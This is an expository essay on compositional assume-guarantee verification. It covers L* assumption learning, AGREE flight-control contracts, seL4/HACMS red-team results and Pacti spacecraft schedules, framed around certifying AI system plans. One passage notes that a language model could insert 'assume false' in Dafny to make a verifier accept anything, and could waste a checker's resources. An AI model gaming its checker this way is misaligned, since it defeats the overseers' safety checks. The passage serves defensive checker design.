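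Showing that the assumptions hold in the world took less work here than it will in almost any other setting, because the chip's source code completely describes its logic. Some work remained, though. For cache protocols, engineers verify a high-level model, and somebody has to show that the circuit behaves like the model. In *Industrial Strength Refinement Checking*, Bingham, Erickson and colleagues (2009) describe proving this as ideal but difficult, and they tested the match during simulation instead. Often no suitable model exists. Talupur, Ray and Erickson (2015) say this is frequently the biggest hurdle to formal methods in industry, and they generate models from message flows to get around it. Physical effects that no logical model contains show up only on the finished chip, and Intel sets aside nine to twelve months for work at that stage.

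When a proof failed, the engineers could also change the design, as McMillan did with his bypass, but mostly only to fix errors. Intel's circuit designers optimise for speed and power, and according to Kaivola and colleagues, verification needs have often had little influence on how they write their code.

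## An experiment on finding assumptions automatically

Intel's engineers found the lemmas for their proofs by hand or took them from design documents. An AI system that needs a certificate for every new plan cannot wait for an engineer to do this, so software would have to choose both how to split the problem and which assumptions to use. In the early 2000s, researchers at NASA began automating the choice of assumptions for software that runs planetary rovers. Their method always ends with a correct answer. A few years later, one of them, Jamieson Cobleigh, helped test whether it also makes it possible to check larger systems, and in most cases it did not.

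### Learning an assumption from questions

*Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification* (Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, 2003) automates the basic rule, in which M₁ guarantees P under the assumption A and M₂ guarantees A. Each component is a finite-state machine that changes state when an event occurs, and an event that two machines share happens only if both take part. The assumption is also a finite-state machine, but it uses only the events at the interface.

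The target is the weakest assumption, which permits every sequence of interface events that cannot lead M₁ into a violation. M₂ satisfies this assumption exactly when the whole system satisfies P. To find it, the method uses L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 and that reconstructs an unknown finite machine by asking questions about it. The search runs as follows:

1. L* asks membership queries, each about one sequence of events: is this sequence acceptable? A program answers by running the sequence against M₁ alone and looking for a violation of P.
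2. L* enters the answers in a table with a row for each sequence and a column for each possible continuation. It treats sequences with identical rows as leading to the same state. When every state's successors match existing rows, the table defines a candidate machine.
3. A model checker tests whether M₁ satisfies P under the candidate. If not, the candidate permits too much, and L* uses the counterexample to extend the table.
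4. If M₁ passes, the model checker tests whether M₂ satisfies the candidate. If it does, P holds for the whole system.
5. If M₂ fails, the program runs the offending sequence against M₁. A violation means that the whole system is unsafe, and the search ends. Otherwise the candidate forbids something harmless, and L* extends the table with that sequence.

Cobleigh and colleagues demonstrate this on a small communication channel. If we rename its events, the channel becomes a bill-paying assistant (M₁) and its bank (M₂). The assistant receives a bill, sends an order and waits for a confirmation before it accepts another bill. The bank receives the order, makes the payment and sends the confirmation. P requires bills and payments to alternate, starting with a bill. The assumption covers the three events that involve the bank: order, payment and confirmation.

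L* first tests single events. A payment alone is unacceptable because it could happen before any bill has arrived. An order alone is harmless, and so is a confirmation, since the assistant accepts no confirmation before it has sent an order. From these results, L* builds a candidate assumption with one state, in which the bank never pays but may do anything else. The check on the assistant rejects this candidate with the sequence bill, order, confirmation, bill, in which the bank confirms an order without paying it and the assistant moves on to the next bill.

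A confirmation is therefore harmless at the start but not after an order, so L* needs two states. The new candidate allows the bank to confirm but not pay at the start, and to pay but not confirm after an order. The payment leads back to the start. The assistant satisfies P under this assumption and the bank satisfies the assumption, which completes the proof.

The next version of the bank can accept several orders before it pays. The answers so far had not distinguished two orders in a row from the start, so the two-state candidate forbids payment after a second order. The new bank therefore fails its check with the sequence order, order, payment. This sequence causes no violation when run against the assistant, because the assistant never sends a second order before a confirmation. L* loosens the candidate, and two more rounds produce the weakest assumption, which has four states, one more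 than the bank it summarizes.

If the weakest assumption has n states, L* proposes at most n − 1 wrong candidates. The number of membership queries grows in proportion to

kn² + n log m

where k is the number of interface events and m is the length of the longest counterexample. With ten events, the term kn² is 1,000 for a ten-state assumption and 10 million for one with a thousand states.

The first realistic test used the program that executes plans on NASA's K9 rover. Two parts of the program shared a variable, and the property required that once one part had read it, the other would not read it until the first had cleared it. L* generated assumptions with one, two, three and five states. The model checker rejected the first three as too weak, and the last led to a real violation, so the property was false. The largest check explored 464 states, compared with 3,630 for checking the whole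 system at once, but the search took 8.6 seconds and the whole-system check took 0.5.

### Every way of splitting a system in two

The rover experiment tried one property and one split, and a different split might have done better or worse. In *Breaking up is hard to do*, Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008) tried every division of the tasks into two groups for a set of systems and properties. A system with ten tasks has 511 such divisions, or twice as many if it matters which group is M₁, as it does in the basic rule. They used two verifiers, LTSA, which Cobleigh had used for the rover, and FLAVERS, which relies on data-flow analysis. They then enlarged the systems by adding copies of repeated tasks and compared the largest size each approach could handle.

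Splitting let Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke verify larger systems in only a few cases, and those systems were only a few sizes larger. In the first version of the study, published in 2006, they wrote that the result "raises doubts about the usefulness" of assume-guarantee reasoning. In 2008 they called the result discouraging but useful for deciding what to research next.

The NASA group described part of the 2006 experiment more favourably in *Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2008). That part tested 13 properties on two systems. One was a model of a self-service petrol station, with customers, pumps and an operator. The other was Chiron, a graphical user interface whose dispatchers notify programs called artists about events. For most of the properties, the group writes, learning performed better than the monolithic check and found assumptions with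 a single state. For the others, the assumptions were much larger and learning did not perform as well.

The two accounts can be reconciled. Adding a fourth cache to the FLASH protocol increased the number of reachable states about sixtyfold. A method that cut memory use by a factor of sixty at every size would save a lot of memory on any one system, but it would make room for only one more cache in the largest system that fits in memory. To reach much larger systems, splitting has to make memory use grow more slowly, which requires assumptions that stay small as the system grows.

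### Why an assumption can outgrow its component

An assumption has to record everything about the past that affects which events are acceptable next. Suppose the assistant attaches a four-digit reference to each order and the specification forbids the bank from returning a different one. The assumption must then permit the bank to return 4821 after an order with that reference and forbid it after any other order. This takes a separate state for each of the 10,000 references, so an assumption written as an explicit state machine is at least as large as a bank that only returns the number. Splitting saves memory only when most of what a component stores is irrelevant to its neighbours.

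If M₁ makes internal choices that do not appear at the interface, the weakest assumption can be much larger than M₁, because it has to track every state that M₁ might be in. A component with 20 states has about a million possible sets of states (2²⁰), and in the worst case the assumption needs a separate state for a large share of these sets.

Some assumptions are far shorter as logical formulas than as machines, but a short assumption may be hard to check. *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Modular Model Checking* (Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi, 2000) establishes the worst case for guarantees about all the ways events may unfold. For ∀CTL, the simpler of the paper's two logics, modular checking is PSPACE-complete, so polynomial memory is enough, but every known algorithm can take exponential time. For the richer logic, ∀CTL*, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so some cases require exponential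 memory whatever the algorithm. By contrast, checking one given model against a ∀CTL formula takes time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula.

The modular problem is harder because the check must cover every environment that satisfies the assumption. One method builds a single machine that includes the behaviour of all these environments, but that machine can be exponentially larger than the formula it comes from. L* avoids that step by producing a deterministic machine directly, which is easy to check but may be enormous. The length of the assumption stated in an action certificate is therefore a poor measure of how much work the checker must do.

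### Smaller interfaces

The most successful improvement to the learning method was leaving events out of the assumption. In an example from Păsăreanu and colleagues, a server must never serve two clients at once. L* learned an eight-state assumption when it used all the interface events, and a three-state assumption that proved the same property when it used only the events in which a client receives or gives up access. In an earlier case study in *Towards a Compositional SPIN*, Păsăreanu and Giannakopoulou picked such a subset by hand and improved on the monolithic check by orders of magnitude.

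Their 2008 method finds the subset automatically, starting with the interface events that the property mentions. A proof with too few events is still valid, but a reported violation may be false, because the missing events might have ruled it out. The program therefore replays each violation with the full interface. If the violation disappears, it adds some of the events on which the two versions differ and starts learning again.

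Reducing the interface helped most with a model of the software on NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers, in which several users compete for shared resources and the rover must never drive and communicate at the same time. With three users and a two-way split, L* had reached 377 states when it hit the 30-minute limit. With the reduced interface, it finished in 12 seconds and produced an eight-state assumption.

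Păsăreanu and colleagues also compared the improved method with monolithic checking, this time splitting each system into more than two parts. They deliberately chose properties that had been difficult for learning. For the largest versions, the results were:

| System | Learned assumptions | Monolithic check |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol station, 5 customers | 5.3 MB, 47 s | 6.3 MB, 0.8 s |
| Chiron, property 1, 5 artists | 7.8 MB, 6.6 s | 13.4 MB, 1.2 s |
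| Chiron, property 2, 5 artists | unfinished after 30 min | 15.7 MB, 1.5 s |
| Mars rovers, 5 users | 19 MB, 35 s | 14 MB, 28 s |
| Mars rovers, 6 users | 47 MB, 92 s | exceeded 1 GB |

In the last row, splitting succeeded where the monolithic check ran out of memory. This was the only such case among 16 combinations of system, property and size. The monolithic check was faster in the other 15, usually by a wide margin.

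The times also exclude the work of choosing the order in which the method handles components. Păsăreanu and colleagues did this beforehand by generating all possible orders and selecting the one with the smallest interfaces. Some of the larger systems had too many orders to generate, so they reused the best order from a smaller version.

In *Learning-based Symbolic Assume-guarantee Reasoning with Automatic Decomposition*, Nam and Alur also automated the split. Their program divides the model into clusters with few connections between them and represents sets of states by formulas instead of listing them. In some cases this reduced the computing resources needed by two or three orders of magnitude, but the program did poorly when the assumption needed too many states. *Decomposing Software Verification using Distributed Summary Synthesis* (2024) split a single program into blocks that separate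 processes analyse in parallel. Each process works out what its block needs to assume on entry and passes conditions to its neighbours. The main hoped-for benefit is a shorter wait for results.

### What the result implies for decomposition in general

The 2006 and 2008 experiments tested only one family of tools, which learn assumptions as explicit machines for systems split in two. L* also aims for the weakest assumption for the set of events it is given, although the client-server example shows that a much smaller one may be enough. A system may therefore have a good decomposition even when these tools fail on it. The cache proofs in the previous section succeeded differently: people wrote lemmas about interchangeable components and used two or three caches to represent any number of caches.

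Even so, the result is evidence against expecting splitting to save work by default. Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke tried every two-way split, so an unlucky choice of split cannot explain what they found. People who write the assumptions themselves face the same difficulty. In *You assume, we guarantee*, Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998) applied assume-guarantee reasoning to large verification problems and found that success depended critically on constructing suitable abstract versions of the components.

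These researchers took their systems as given, but an AI system that proposes actions can change its plan. If a plan needs a complicated assumption about the bank, the system can look for another plan that needs a simpler one, such as a plan that waits for each payment to clear before sending the next order. The safe plans that are also easy to certify may be a small fraction of all safe plans, but the system needs to find only one that accomplishes the task.

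### Language models as proposers

Since the model checker tests every assumption, a language model could replace L*. The language model might recognise a familiar kind of component and guess a good assumption without thousands of queries.

The programming language Dafny is convenient for testing this. A Dafny programmer writes a precondition and a postcondition for each function, and a verifier checks each function separately, relying only on the contracts of the functions it calls. Verification fails for a function's callers if its contract is too weak, and for the function itself if the contract is too strong.

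The design note *compositional synthesis findings* (2026), from a software project that had considered this approach, cites results from DafnyComp, a benchmark of Dafny programs with several functions. Across 13 language models, success levelled off at 3.69% on the first attempt and 7% within eight attempts. Increasing the number of attempts from four to eight raised success by only 0.8% on average.

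Those success rates are low, and they level off with more attempts. If each attempt had an independent 3.69% chance of success, at least one of eight attempts would succeed about 26% of the time. The actual figure of 7% suggests that a few programs were easy and the models kept failing on the rest, so retrying against a sound checker would not have solved them.

The design note concludes that the plateau is "architectural", but its evidence doesn't establish this, because repeated sampling from one generation of models cannot show what a better model would do. The benchmark papers behind the note appeared between July 2025 and early 2026, so they tested older models than the current ones. The note is also a second-hand source. Its figures are a reason to measure how well models write contracts for interacting components separately from how well they handle single functions, but they do not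 set a limit on what current systems can do.

### What a wrong proposal costs

If a sound checker tests each assumption, a wrong one only wastes time, as with the three rejected candidates for the rover. The delay can still matter if an action has a deadline, and a hostile proposer could waste the checker's resources by sending many bad certificates. Limiting the time and memory spent on each certificate deals with this, provided that the checker treats running out of time as a refusal.

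An assumption that the checker accepts without proof can let an unsafe action pass. In Dafny, the "assume" statement makes the verifier treat a condition as true from that point on. Programmers use it as a placeholder while they develop a proof. A language model that writes "assume false" can make the verifier accept whatever comes next, because a contradiction implies every statement. A checker for action certificates has to reject such statements, or list them for someone else to approve.

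The same danger arises at the edge of the world model, where step 4 of the learning method may have no trustworthy model of M₂ to check. Cobleigh and colleagues suggest that L* can learn the weakest assumption from M₁ alone when M₂ is unknown. This assumption describes precisely what the surroundings must do for the plan to be safe. A monitor could use it to watch for violations while the plan runs, but it isn't evidence that the surroundings will behave that way.

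### How the four costs compare

The times that Păsăreanu and colleagues report cover the whole search, including all the rejected candidates. With an action certificate, a proposer could do that search on its own computers and submit only the final assumption, so the checker would run each component's check only once. For the rover, the checker would have avoided the three failed rounds.

Memory use is a better guide to the checker's workload, because the reported memory figures are for the most demanding checks in each search. The improved method used less memory than the monolithic check in 7 of the 16 comparisons. Moving the search to the proposer therefore removes most of the delay but does not reliably make the checks smaller.

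Fitting the contracts together adds little work in the two-component rule, since it means checking M₂ against the assumption. With more components, M₂ is all the remaining components, which the method has to split again. Each assumption then becomes the property that the next component must help guarantee, so an overly detailed early assumption makes the later checks harder.

Neither L* nor a language model reduces the work of showing that the assumptions hold in the world, but the learned assumptions can make tests of the real code more useful. In *Assume-Guarantee Testing*, Blundell, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu divided system requirements into requirements for individual components and tested each component's code against its own. They found a mismatch between a component and its design that a test of the whole system would have missed.

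## Flight control software built from contracts

Aircraft makers can base some of their contracts on existing requirements. Certification guidance already calls for them to break the requirements for an aircraft into requirements for each system, then for each computer and finally for each program. Engineers at the avionics company Rockwell Collins, now part of Collins Aerospace, worked with the University of Minnesota on AGREE (Assume-Guarantee Reasoning Environment), a tool that treats these layers of requirements as contracts and checks that each layer implies the one above.

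### How AGREE proves one layer from the next

AGREE works on a model of the system's architecture, which lists the components and the connections between them. An engineer attaches a contract to each component. Take a system with assumption A and guarantee G, built from components with assumptions A₁ to Aₙ and guarantees G₁ to Gₙ. AGREE asks a model checker to prove two kinds of statement for every clock tick:

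- for each component i, Aᵢ holds now if A has held so far, every component's guarantee held up to the previous tick, and the guarantees of the components before i in a fixed order have held up to now;
- G holds now if A and all of G₁ to Gₙ have held up to now.

The fixed order keeps circular arguments sound, as McMillan's ranking of lemmas does.

The model checker proves these statements by induction over time. It uses an SMT solver, a program that handles numbers as well as true-or-false variables, so it doesn't enumerate the possible values of a sensor signal.

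To check inside a component, AGREE uses that component's contract as the new A and G and repeats the check with its parts. It continues down to components with no parts in the model, whose contracts it takes as true.

### A flight control system with four computers

In *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (2015), Backes, Cofer and colleagues applied the tool to a control system that NASA designed for a simulated transport aircraft. The system has four computers that cross-check one another. Each contains a component that selects sensor values, one that computes the control laws, and one that scales the commands to the actuators, which move the control surfaces. Backes and colleagues left several other parts of the computers out of the analysis.

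| Component | Copies | Inputs | Outputs | Guarantees | Time to prove from its parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight control system | 1 | 13 | 12 | 2 | 7 s |
| Flight control computer | 4 | 11 | 22 | 9 | 115 s |
| Output selection | 4 | 9 | 4 | 9 | lowest level |
| Input selection | 4 | 9 | 18 | 11 | lowest level |
| Control laws | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | lowest level |

The 17 components need only five contracts because the four computers are alike. The proofs ran on a laptop, and each involved hundreds of variables. Backes and colleagues do not report a time for checking the whole system as one model, so their study doesn't show how much time splitting the system saved.

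One original requirement was that the aircraft keep a certain Cooper-Harper rating after any two simultaneous failures. Test pilots use the Cooper-Harper scale to rate how easy an aircraft is to fly, and no solver can evaluate a pilot's opinion. Backes and colleagues therefore proved two properties they considered necessary for a good rating. One is that the average of the four signals to an actuator stays between fixed limits, however many units fail. The other is that the number of valid signals never rises, so a failed computer cannot come back.

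The proof of the upper limit uses all three layers. The redundant actuators push on the same control surface in parallel, so when one computer fails, the others must command more force. The output component multiplies its command by 4/k, where k is the number of computers still working. If the original command is at most *high*, each working computer sends at most (4/k) × *high*, and this limit is part of the computer's contract. A failed computer sends zero. The four signals therefore add up to at most k × (4/k) × *high* = 4 × *high*, and their average is at most *high*. The top-level proof relies only on the limits in the computers' contracts, not on how a computer selects its sensor values.

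A proof of this kind is only as good as the translation from English into formulas. Backes and colleagues' English description says that the number of computers with a *failed* output component only ever falls. Their formula requires that the number of *valid* signals never rise, which is the opposite and clearly what they meant. A model checker processes only the formula, so it cannot detect a mismatch with the English.

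### Errors in the requirements

The study found errors in three ways. Some appeared when the engineers wrote the English requirements as formulas. For example, a table specified how the input component should combine four sensor values when their spread was less than or greater than a tolerance, but not when it was equal to the tolerance.

Model checking showed that the design of the input component did not always meet its requirement. When two redundant sensors disagreed, the component was required to use an equivalent value from a separate navigation sensor, but the design sometimes averaged that value with the reading from the redundant sensor that agreed with it. The domain experts decided that the design was right and changed the requirement. Backes and colleagues write that this happened often.

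The third error was a contradiction between two requirements for the output component. It had to multiply an actuator command by 0 if the command had failed permanently, but by 1 if the computer's data link to the other computers had failed. Nobody had specified what to do if both failed. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (2015) reports that the component had 17 requirements in English, and that both the engineers who wrote them and those who formalised them missed the conflict. AGREE found it with a realizability check, which tests whether any component could obey the contract for every permitted input. The fix was to give one rule priority.

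Contradictory guarantees are dangerous in a layered proof for the same reason as "assume false" in Dafny. If the guarantees at one level contradict each other in some case, the proof one level up passes trivially for that case. Here, the contradiction arose in a double failure, which was the situation the top-level requirement was about. Proving each contract against a real component would remove the danger, because no component can satisfy a contradictory guarantee. A checker of action certificates that accepts any contract on trust needs a realizability check or something equivalent.

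### Contracts at the lowest level

Someone still has to show that the lowest-level components satisfy their contracts. *From Design Contracts to Component Requirements Verification* (Liu, Backes and colleagues, 2016) reports that developers traditionally do this with tests and code reviews. Neither is exhaustive, so they can miss an error that invalidates the proofs about higher-level components. Engineers also translated contracts by hand into the component's language, which took time and introduced mistakes.

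Liu and colleagues automated the translation with a tool that turns each contract into an observer, a small program that monitors a component's inputs and outputs and reports whether the guarantee holds. A second model checker then proves that the observer never reports a failure. They tried this on an aircraft braking system and a medical infusion pump.

AGREE's integers can be arbitrarily large and its real numbers are exact, while the code uses integers of limited size and rounds its decimals. The second model checker also treats rounded numbers as exact, so both proofs can succeed even when rounding makes the running program break the contract.

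### Aircraft under attack

Contracts describe how components affect one another through their interfaces. On a shared computer, a faulty or hostile program may also bypass the interfaces and overwrite another program's memory. The High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, addressed this by using a verified operating system kernel to enforce the interfaces.

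The kernel, seL4, keeps programs apart and lets them communicate only through channels the designer has set up. Its developers proved that its roughly 10,000 lines of C code behave as specified and that no program can modify data outside its permissions. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the kernel took about two person-years and the 480,000-line proof about eleven.

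The researchers worked on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. Professional penetration testers first attacked the original versions and took control of the quadcopter in flight. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the testers compromised the helicopter within an hour.

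The researchers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software in a language that rules out memory errors, and used AGREE to check properties of the architecture. They proved that the quadcopter discards every unauthenticated or malformed message, and that any valid command that reaches it eventually gets to the motor controller. The red team had six weeks, all the source code and all the design documents, but could not break in remotely.

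In the next phase, the researchers put the camera software in an ordinary Linux system, which ran in its own partition on top of seL4. They gave the red team administrator rights inside that partition, as if an earlier attack had succeeded. The red team could destroy the camera application but could not escape the partition or disturb the flight, even when it attacked the quadcopter in mid-air.

The programme ended with a similar test on the helicopter in February 2017. According to DARPA (2025), two test pilots were on board. One attack came from a USB device that an attacker could have planted during maintenance, and another from rogue camera software that tried to redirect the aircraft. Neither affected its safe operation. In its final report, the red team called the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack" and reported no memory corruption or breach of isolation in the verified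 components it had assessed.

The Linux partition is the most instructive part for assume-guarantee reasoning because its contract guarantees almost nothing. The proof allows it to send any message over its one permitted channel, so nobody had to verify Linux. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by seL4's developers, explains that the security of the mission computer, which handles communications and the camera, depends on the kernel and one trusted component that decrypts and authenticates messages. Designers of AI agents can use the same kind of isolation.

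### What HACMS did not try to prove

Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may give any command, including one that crashes the aircraft. They thought it would be a mistake to limit in advance what a legitimate operator of a military aircraft may do. HACMS therefore protected the aircraft from outsiders and compromised parts, but not from its authorised user. An action certificate, by contrast, has to constrain the system that gives the commands, even when that system is authorised.

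The programme also excluded hardware attacks and attacks that needed physical access, apart from later tests that simulated a dishonest maintenance worker or supplier. It could not guarantee that commands would arrive, since anyone can jam a radio link. seL4's confidentiality proof does not cover leaks through timing, and the article by its developers assumes that the encryption is strong and correctly implemented. The helicopter's flight control computer ran a commercial operating system that had not been formally verified. The team accepted this because the mission computer shielded it from the outside world.

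Some links between the proofs were also informal. The theorems covered the kernel and its configuration, but only a prose argument connected them to the security of the whole aircraft. In a keynote abstract for the seL4 Summit (2026), Anjana Rajan writes more generally that each component may behave exactly as proven while the system as a whole remains unpredictable.

HACMS built a geofence that overrides other software to keep the aircraft inside a permitted area, whatever might cause it to leave. This is close to what a safety specification for actions would require. The team proved the geofence functionally correct on the helicopter, but it works only if the aircraft's position reading is right, and no proof about the geofence can show that.

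### Evidence about sensors, actuators and air

Every model in this section depends on an assumption about physical things. The flight control proof bounds the average *signal* to the actuators. It does not cover an actuator that jams or runs away regardless of its signal, although the original requirement explicitly mentioned both. It also does not show that the sensors measure the aircraft's motion correctly, or that a given movement of a control surface produces the expected force at a given speed. AGREE cannot check any of this, because neither source code nor a contract defines how the air behaves.

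Aviation engineers gather this evidence by other means. They measure sensors and actuators on test rigs, study the airframe in wind tunnels, and then fly prototypes in progressively harder conditions. The results hold only for the conditions tested, so the manufacturer publishes operating limits, such as those on speed, altitude and weight, and pilots have to stay within them. In contract terms, an operating limit is an assumption that the operator agrees to keep true.

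Redundancy weakens the remaining assumptions, because the proof requires only enough of the sensors to be right, not all of them. When four sensors disagree, NASA's design averages the middle two values, so even if one sensor is wildly wrong, the result lies within the range of the other three. This works only if the sensors don't all fail together, and ice can block several airspeed probes at once. Similarly, four computers with the same contract will all repeat any error in it.

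Tests cannot directly establish the reliability that aviation demands. The handling requirement makes an exception for actuator failures that engineers have shown to be "extremely improbable", which for large airliners conventionally means about one in a billion per flight hour. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to accumulate a billion hours. Engineers instead measure failure rates for individual parts and combine them by arguing that the parts fail independently, which is another assumption they must justify.

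### Newer tools

Since 2025, researchers have mostly tried to make these methods usable by ordinary engineers. In *Creating Better System Models*, Kahn, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) blame the methods' limited use on a lack of commercial tools, poor integration with existing software and cryptic results. Collins Aerospace (2025) has built AGREE-Dog, an AI assistant for AGREE, and says the barriers to adoption include the difficulty of writing properties and explaining counterexamples.

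Hatcliff (2025) presents a toolchain that carries contracts from the requirements to the code, where they are also the basis for automated tests and run-time monitors. The example is an infant incubator with six real-time tasks and about 36 component-level requirements. The toolchain connects the layers better than the earlier combination of AGREE and code review, and the monitors can check some assumptions while the device is in use.

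*Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering* (Tahat, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) proposes using generative AI for much of the work of turning English requirements into verified code. An abstract by Tahat and colleagues on the same project lists hallucinations, token costs and limited domain data as obstacles. A proof checker can catch a hallucinated proof, but a hallucinated requirement may pass every check, so people most need to read the requirements the AI writes.

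DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) announces that the US Air Force will also use tools based on formal methods on the MQ-9 Reaper, a drone already in service. Contracts are harder to apply to components that work only most of the time, as learned ones do. *Leveraging Compositional Methods for Modeling and Verification of an Autonomous Taxi System* (Pinto, Corso and Schmerling, 2023) applies contracts to an autonomous taxiing system for aircraft and lists probabilistic contracts for imperfect implementations among the things still missing.

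### Paying once per design or once per action

Checking that the flight control system's contracts fit together took about two minutes of computing, by far the least effort of any step. Finding the decomposition took little effort because the architecture already existed, but stating the contracts precisely took much more. Backes and colleagues had to redo many of their first formulas once they received descriptions of the interfaces. Brat, Bushnell and colleagues (2015) report in *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System* that a NASA team studying the same simulated aircraft needed several person-months for its verification work.

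Proving individual components can take far more work, as the eleven person-years spent on the seL4 kernel show, but every system that uses the kernel can rely on the same proof. The kernel's developers claim that systems built on it can now achieve high assurance for less than traditional testing costs. That may be true for the next aircraft, since its developers won't have to prove the kernel again.

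The physical evidence is affordable for the same reason. If testing a design costs £500 million and the fleet makes ten million flights, the tests cost £50 a flight. An AI system that takes a new action every minute takes 525,600 actions a year. If each action needed only £1,000 of fresh evidence about the world, the evidence would cost more than £500 million every year. Time is an even tighter constraint. In the six weeks that the HACMS red team had to examine one version of a vehicle, such a system would have submitted 60,480 certificates.

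However, flight tests cover a range of speeds, weights and weather, so airlines don't repeat them for each new route within that range. Action certificates could reuse evidence in the same way if the system's plans stayed within conditions already tested. The same evidence that a bank enforces its £100 cap applies to every bill the assistant pays through that bank, but a plan that moves the account to a different bank needs new evidence before the first payment.

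## Spacecraft and driving plans checked step by step

A plan is already divided into steps, and each step can have a contract whose assumption describes the states in which the step may begin and whose guarantee describes the states in which it may end. Two steps fit together if the second can begin in every state in which the first may end. Each step in a simple sequence depends only on earlier ones, so checking the sequence requires no rule for circular reasoning. Engineers have tried this approach on space missions and on driving, and of all existing uses of contracts, it is the closest to an action certificate.

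### Eliminating the state in between

Take a satellite that has to turn its antenna towards Earth, a manoeuvre called a slew, and then send data to the ground, called a downlink. The slew needs a battery charge of at least 30% and uses at most 10 percentage points. The downlink needs at least 50% and uses at most 20 points. Let b₀ be the charge at the start, b₁ the charge after the slew and b₂ the charge after the downlink. The contracts are:

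- slew: if b₀ ≥ 30, then b₁ ≥ b₀ − 10;
- downlink: if b₁ ≥ 50, then b₂ ≥ b₁ − 20.

The ground controllers know b₀ when they decide whether to start, but they don't know b₁. The slew guarantees only that b₁ is at least b₀ − 10, so they can be sure that b₁ ≥ 50 only if b₀ − 10 ≥ 50, which means b₀ ≥ 60. This is stricter than the slew's own condition and replaces it. Combining the two guarantees gives b₂ ≥ b₀ − 30. The contract for the pair is therefore:

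if b₀ ≥ 60, then b₂ ≥ b₀ − 30.

The intermediate variable b₁ has disappeared, and a longer plan can treat the pair as a single step.

For a longer plan, the calculation starts at the last step and works backwards. If a step needs a charge of at least a and uses at most u, and the steps after it need at least r, then the plan from that step onwards needs at least the larger of a and r + u. Each step takes one addition and one comparison, so even a plan with a thousand steps takes very little computation to check.

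Now add a charging step that can begin at any level and either adds at least 40 points or fills the battery. The required starting charge depends on the order:

| Sequence | Charge needed at the start |
|---|---|
| slew, downlink | 60% |
| downlink, slew | 50% |
| charge, slew, downlink | 20% |
| slew, charge, downlink | 30% |
| slew, downlink, charge | 60% |

Charging last does not help, because the battery may already be too low for the downlink. Charging between the slew and the downlink helps less than charging first, because the slew still needs its 30%.

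Swapping the steps, as in the second row, saves ten points. But the slew points the antenna at Earth, so a satellite that sends its data first may send it into empty space. The contracts allow this order because they cover only the battery. To rule it out, the engineer has to add the antenna's direction to the state that each step passes to the next.

### Twenty thousand spacecraft schedules

A real mission has too many variables to eliminate by hand. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that eliminates them automatically for contracts written as linear inequalities. Whereas AGREE checks whether the contracts of the parts imply a contract that an engineer has proposed for the whole, Pacti computes the contract for the whole, so the engineer can see what a sequence requires and what it guarantees.

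To join two steps, Pacti first uses the first step's guarantees to rewrite the second step's assumptions in terms of variables known at the start. It then loosens the combined guarantees until they no longer mention the variables in between, and deletes any inequality that the others already imply. The rewriting can make the assumptions stricter than necessary, and the loosening can make the guarantees weaker than necessary. Both err on the safe side, because the composed contract never guarantees more than the steps deliver. If the first step cannot satisfy the second step's assumptions, Pacti reports an error.

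The tool can also work out the contract of a missing part, an operation called the quotient. If the satellite has 45% charge and has to slew and then downlink, the missing first step must leave the battery at 60% or more. This would help an AI system whose plan the checker has refused, because the contract describes what the system has to insert.

Rouquette, Pinto and Incer (2024), in *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, applied Pacti to a small spacecraft that approaches an asteroid, takes measurements and sends them to Earth. The spacecraft can do only one of four tasks at a time, because each requires it to face a different way:

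| Task | Battery charge | Data stored on board | Uncertainty about the trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send data to Earth | falls | falls | rises |
| Observe the asteroid | falls | rises | falls |
| Correct the course | falls | no change | rises |
| Charge the battery | rises | no change | rises |

Two more variables record the total data the spacecraft has gathered and its progress along its trajectory. Most of the guarantees bound a change by a minimum and a maximum rate multiplied by the task's duration. For example, if observing uses between 0.1 and 0.2 points of charge a second, 100 seconds of observing uses between 10 and 20 points. Rouquette and colleagues wrote separate contracts for power, data and navigation, composed each kind along the sequence, and then merged the three results into one contract.

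In the five-step version, the spacecraft sends data, charges, observes, heats its thrusters and fires them. Pacti derived the condition that the initial charge must cover the first step's highest possible consumption, although that step's contract assumed only that the charge was not negative.

Rouquette and colleagues then generated 200 versions of the schedule, with different rates for power, data and navigation, and paired each with 100 sets of mission requirements, such as a minimum battery charge of between 60% and 90%. They did this for schedules of 5 and of 20 steps on a single 16-core workstation:

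| | 5 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Building the schedules' contracts | 16.3 s | 97.8 s |
| Checking 20,000 combinations | 3 min 10 s | 4 min 11 s |
| Largest merged contract | 81 constraints, 35 variables | 275 constraints, 125 variables |
| Admissible combinations | 401 | 244 |

The checks ran at about 105 combinations a second for the short schedules and 80 for the long ones. Making the plan four times as long increased the checking time per combination by only about a third, although the contracts took six times as long to build. The study's text reports an admissible share of less than 1%, but these counts give 2.0% and 1.2%.

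These run times are encouraging for action certificates, but they come from a weaker test than a certificate needs. Rouquette and colleagues called a combination admissible if the schedule was compatible with the requirements, which they tested by merging the two. Merging collects both sets of constraints in one contract, so a successful merge shows only that the schedule can meet the requirements. A certificate has to show refinement, meaning that every outcome the schedule permits meets the requirements. Pacti can check this too, using linear programming, a standard and fast method for problems with linear inequalities. Rouquette and colleagues did so in a second study, of an aircraft's fuel system, but the times in the table are not for that check.

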